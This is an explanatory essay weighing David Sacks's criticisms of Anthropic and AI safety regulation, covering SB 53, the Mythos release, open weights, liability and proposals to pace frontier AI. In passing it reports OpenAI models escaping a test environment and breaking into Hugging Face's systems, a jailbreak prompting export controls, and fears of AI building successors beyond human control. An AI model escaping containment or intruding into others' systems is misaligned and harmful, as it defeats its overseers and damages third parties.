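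SB 53 is poorly suited to promoting "woke AI". It requires companies to address catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The reporting rules don't mention discrimination, diversity or the political slant of a model's answers.

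### Who was behind the state laws

The history of SB 53 does not support the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener had tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up the expert group that Cuéllar helped lead. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its required tests were too rigid. SB 1047 would have been a greater barrier to competitors than SB 53, so Anthropic would have had more reason to favor it if it had wanted regulation mainly for that purpose.

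Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with three advocacy groups as sponsors. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists labor unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media among its supporters, while several business and technology trade groups opposed it. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28, more than three months before Anthropic endorsed it. The endorsement may still have mattered, because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and could now cite a leading AI company's support. Anthropic was also involved before it announced its support, since it had a part in the revenue exemption.

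Anthropic's role in other states' laws is harder to find. Sacks's October posts offered no evidence that Anthropic was involved in Colorado's discrimination law, which he also attacked in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. Anthropic did fight the moratorium, but nearly every senator voted against it, so the company can't take much of the credit or blame for the result.

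### Sincerity and the Mythos dispute

Sacks's phrase "fear-mongering" suggests that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their own warnings, or at least exaggerate them. The evidence on their sincerity mostly favors Anthropic. Clark and Amodei wrote about the misbehaving boat in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed and long before it had a product to protect. The technology journalist Albergotti concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that the two men "aren't faking it". Even Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks Anthropic is hypocritical for building the technology it fears, agreed that its employees are genuinely worried.

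In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how laws against Sunday liquor sales had two kinds of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who sold more when the shops were closed. Anthropic could resemble both, sincerely supporting AI regulation and also profiting from it. 404 Media observed that many critics of the AI industry would also say frightening talk is good for business because it makes a company's products sound powerful.

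When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was so good at hacking that only selected organizations would get access, which they could use to secure their software. Sacks, who had left his White House post the month before, accused the company of marketing through fear. The suspicion was reasonable, since calling a product too dangerous to sell widely draws a lot of attention to it.

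In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. So Anthropic had not invented the danger, but the evidence did not support the claim that Mythos had transformed every part of hacking.

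Officials in Sacks's own camp took the model seriously. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had encouraged the heads of major banks to test it and that, according to one official, every agency except the Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by May the White House regarded Anthropic's newest models as "too powerful to ignore".

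Anthropic's annual revenue rate had meanwhile risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion. The warnings evidently didn't drive customers away. But most customers couldn't buy Mythos, so its publicity can't explain much of the growth.

Fear of AI has also hurt Anthropic. Later in 2026 the Trump administration temporarily barred the company from selling two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners because of national security concerns, Dastin reported. It isn't clear how much Anthropic's own warnings contributed to that decision, but a company that tells the government its products are dangerous can't control what rules the government writes in response.

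### Sacks's own investments

Critics have made the same charge of self-interest against Sacks. He stayed at Craft Ventures while advising the president, and in July 2025 the firm led or joined a $22 million investment in Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Gizmodo noted that Vultron mentioned in its announcement that Craft's co-founder was the White House AI adviser. In November 2025 The New York Times reviewed his financial disclosures and counted at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Many such companies would benefit from lighter regulation.

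Sacks and Craft have said they sold large parts of their AI and crypto holdings. White House ethics waivers allowed him to work on both subjects while keeping some investments. He called the Times article a hoax, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money. The sales reduce his conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the waivers legally allowed him to keep a financial interest in the industry whose rules he was helping to write.

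Axios' *New AI battle* raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides: Sacks complains of regulatory capture although he comes from venture capital, and Anthropic talks of fear while raising billions to build more powerful AI. Neither accusation settles the argument about regulation, because the two sides' financial interests don't change the revenue threshold in SB 53 or what Mythos can do to a vulnerable program. Those interests are a good reason to check both sides' claims, most of which can be checked.

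More telling evidence would be a decision that helped one side financially and that its stated principles couldn't explain. Examples would be Anthropic lobbying to bring small developers under the full reporting rules without showing that their models were dangerous, or Sacks pushing for an exemption that helped Craft's companies and left their competitors regulated. Neither has come to light.

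## Whether competition and liability can replace safety regulation

A law that benefits Anthropic could still be good if AI is dangerous and nothing else makes developers careful. Sacks thinks competition and lawsuits already do most of what such a law would do, because rivals keep any one company from controlling AI and a company that hurts people has to pay them.

### How dangerous AI is

In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. In the post, which New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces, he said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He said that the leading models instead had similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking one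 another, which should be impossible if one of them had achieved take-off.

*Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Sacks also counted five major American companies competing at the frontier. Sacks wrote that models still needed people to supply context, prompt them heavily and check the results, and that they were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

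This was good evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI could speed up research at every leading company at once. If one lab reaches each level of ability six months after another, and AI then doubles the speed of both, the lag will shrink to three months and the two will look as competitive as ever.

Sacks was right that competition would last, and no single company has pulled far ahead. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Box chief executive Aaron Levie described "constant leapfrogging" between labs, and two security evaluations found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. But the self-improvement that was supposed to drive a take-off seems to have begun, with AI doing a growing share of AI research. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,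 OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing most of the code it merged. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

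Competition also does little about a model that its own developer fails to control. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A company racing its rivals also has a reason to cut its testing short. Sacks could reply that rival models help defenders, and Amodei agrees that AI will be among the best defenses against dangerous AI.

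The *All-In* hosts have conceded that AI poses a real existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Sacks conceded less when he told Hewitt that *Terminator* fears were close to science fiction. Once he grants that the risk isn't zero, he needs to show that regulation would do more harm than it prevents, or that something else would reduce the risk as well as regulation would.

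### Whether to spread AI or control it

Sacks thinks that regulation would put too much power in too few hands. In August 2026, he wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side believes it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026) reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Open-weight models are central to Sacks's case for spreading power. In his August 2025 post, he said they offer 80% to 90% of the capability of the best models at 10% to 20% of the cost. Anyone with the right hardware can run one privately and modify it, and no company or government can switch it off. This is a strong argument for open-weight models if you fear "Orwellian AI", as Sacks does.

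Open weights are risky because their developer can't control them after release. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw or cut off a user who is planning an attack, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a skilled user can train the safeguards away. If open models trail the best closed ones by some months, rules that cover only closed models will delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long. Amodei raised a different problem, that open models still take a lot of computing resources to run, so they spread power less than their supporters suggest. He said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

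The August exchange started on *All-In*, where the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the vision Baker described "hubristic". After Amodei defended the company on X, Sacks wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait in line for a driver's license. He said models would queue for testing and approval while China accepted no such constraint.

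Sacks had an actual proposal to criticize. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for "more serious and binding regulation" modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposal goes much further than SB 53 and gives Sacks a better example of Clark's "more ambitious things" than he had in October 2025.

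Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions, like the one in SB 53, for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. But a startup that succeeds will eventually outgrow those exemptions, just as it becomes a threat to Anthropic, and a three-month wait for approval would hurt a company with one product more than a company with several. The wait would also hurt the leading company, because it would lose most of its lead if its nearest rival were four months behind.

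Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Restaurants are a poor comparison, since opening one costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. Amodei's comparison with aviation is closer, but it supports Sacks's argument. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large airliners, and certification helps keep others out, though the cost of designing an airliner probably matters more. On China, Kahn correctly replied that it already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content, but labeling rules don't delay a model's release.

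By then the Trump administration's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had shown what government control over releases could look like. To comply, Anthropic shut both models off on June 12, 2026, and kept them off for several weeks. According to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt, a jailbreak, or a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Masnick accused Trump's supporters in venture capital of cheering on exactly what they had said Biden would do.

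Sacks later spoke out against limits on releases. After the White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, he wrote that Trump had set out to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

It is hard to hold that view and also defend the Fable 5 order. The best defense would be that the order was temporary and responded to a specific flaw in a type of model that Anthropic itself had called dangerous, while a "DMV for AI" would be permanent and cover every powerful model. But an improvised order can be worse for a company than a permanent rule. Nolan described the administration as restricting and selectively releasing models "with few rules or transparency", so a developer could not know in advance what would get its model blocked.

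The episode is better evidence for Sacks's fear of central control than anything in SB 53. Officials took a leading model away from all its users, which they could not have done if its weights had been open. Amodei's June proposal would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism. Those protections would have to work even when the administration disliked the company, a difficulty that the order against "woke AI" also presents.

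### Who should restrain the developers

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole frontier if that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

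Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted government help because none of them could credibly slow down alone. This is a collective action problem. Suppose there are two labs, and each values the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 1 if both race, because racing makes a disaster more likely. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other lab does, a lab gets one point more by racing. So both race and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by slowing down.

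Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step solution. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

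Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to ...". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected both an antitrust waiver and an approval process that would supersede product liability. He told the companies they wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

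This advice could conflict with antitrust law, which exists to prevent competitors from making agreements such as one to hold back better products. Safety is not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies can lawfully share safety research, and each can slow down on its own. But if Sacks wants them to agree not to build something, they have reason to ask whether the agreement is legal. He is also right to be suspicious of a broad antitrust waiver, since companies that agree on how fast to improve their products are also agreeing on how hard to compete. A waiver limited to specific safety measures, under government supervision,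 would be less open to abuse.

Sacks also objected to METR, an AI testing group that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The concern is reasonable whatever the facts about METR, because an evaluator should not depend on the company it evaluates. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a public regulator. The obvious way to make AI evaluators equally independent is to have them answer to one too, but Sacks doesn't want a regulator for AI.

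### What lawsuits can and can't do

Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injures them. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the maker was careless. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Sacks has good arguments for relying on liability. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that liability grows with the harm a product does, whereas an audit is a fixed cost. (Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column.) Liability also doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions will work, and Amodei conceded in June that regulators often don't know. A developer that expects to pay for accidents can decide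 for itself how to prevent them.

Sacks's worry that approval would replace liability also has a basis. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many state-law suits against their makers. Congress could avoid this by stating in an AI law that approval is no defense in court.

The EU, sometimes offered as a model for using liability, combines it with safety regulation. Constantin reported that, from December 9, 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. The EU's AI Act also places safety duties on developers of the most powerful models.

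Liability is a weak deterrent when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might soon be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a lab worth $1 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $300 billion in damage, the expected harm is $300 million a year. But the lab can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 million a year, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. A severe enough disaster might also leave no courts to hear the case.

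Sacks's best answer is that the leading labs are no longer small. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so it has a great deal to lose. A company's value would probably collapse after a catastrophe, before the victims could collect, but the threat of that loss would still be a strong deterrent. This answer fails, however, for the small developers and open-weight projects that Sacks most wants to protect from regulation. Requiring them to buy insurance would help, but that requirement is itself a regulation, and a costly one for a startup.

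Victims also have to prove what caused their injury. If a criminal uses several chatbots to plan an attack, it may be impossible to show which one helped, or whether a search engine would have been just as useful. With an open-weight model, there may be no record of the conversation, and someone other than the developer may have removed the safeguards. The developer can also argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the injury.

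Sacks made a version of that last argument against Colorado's discrimination law. He can distinguish the two cases, since he was objecting to liability for accurate answers, and a model that helps someone build a weapon does a different sort of harm. But in both cases someone other than the developer decides how to use the tool. Product liability will miss many of the worst misuses of AI unless developers are answerable for what their users do, in which case Sacks has accepted more of Colorado's reasoning than he admitted. Product liability in the United States is also mostly state law, so a federal law that overrode state rules on AI, as Sacks has wanted, would have to exempt these lawsuits for his alternative to work.

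### The November proposal

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes that a federal law include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. He still opposes a halt, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Anthropic itself will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

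Sacks could fairly cite all this as proof that a company can slow down without a waiver or a law, and without losing its investors. He could also quote Amodei, who argues in the same essay that good safety practices spread through the industry because job candidates prefer companies that have them. But the law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company is willing to wait if its rivals have to wait too.

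Some critics thought Amodei asked for too little. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an international deal and would pause AI research now to help get one. On this view, a purely American law would fail because it would not bind China, as Sacks argues, and the remedy is an agreement that includes China.

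Sacks objected the same day to a proposed threshold of 10^25 training operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Leading models use about 100 times as many operations (10^27), so he said the rules would reach smaller firms and independent developers, who could bear the costs less easily than the big labs.

This is a better argument than the one he made against SB 53, whose threshold is ten times higher. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 operations, but that is only about half the estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10^25. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for a model at 10^27. Few independent developers have $14 million to spend on a training run, but many startups do. A law with a threshold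 this low would give smaller competitors the advantage Amodei says he wants for them only if it also exempted companies with little revenue or required much less of models far from the frontier.
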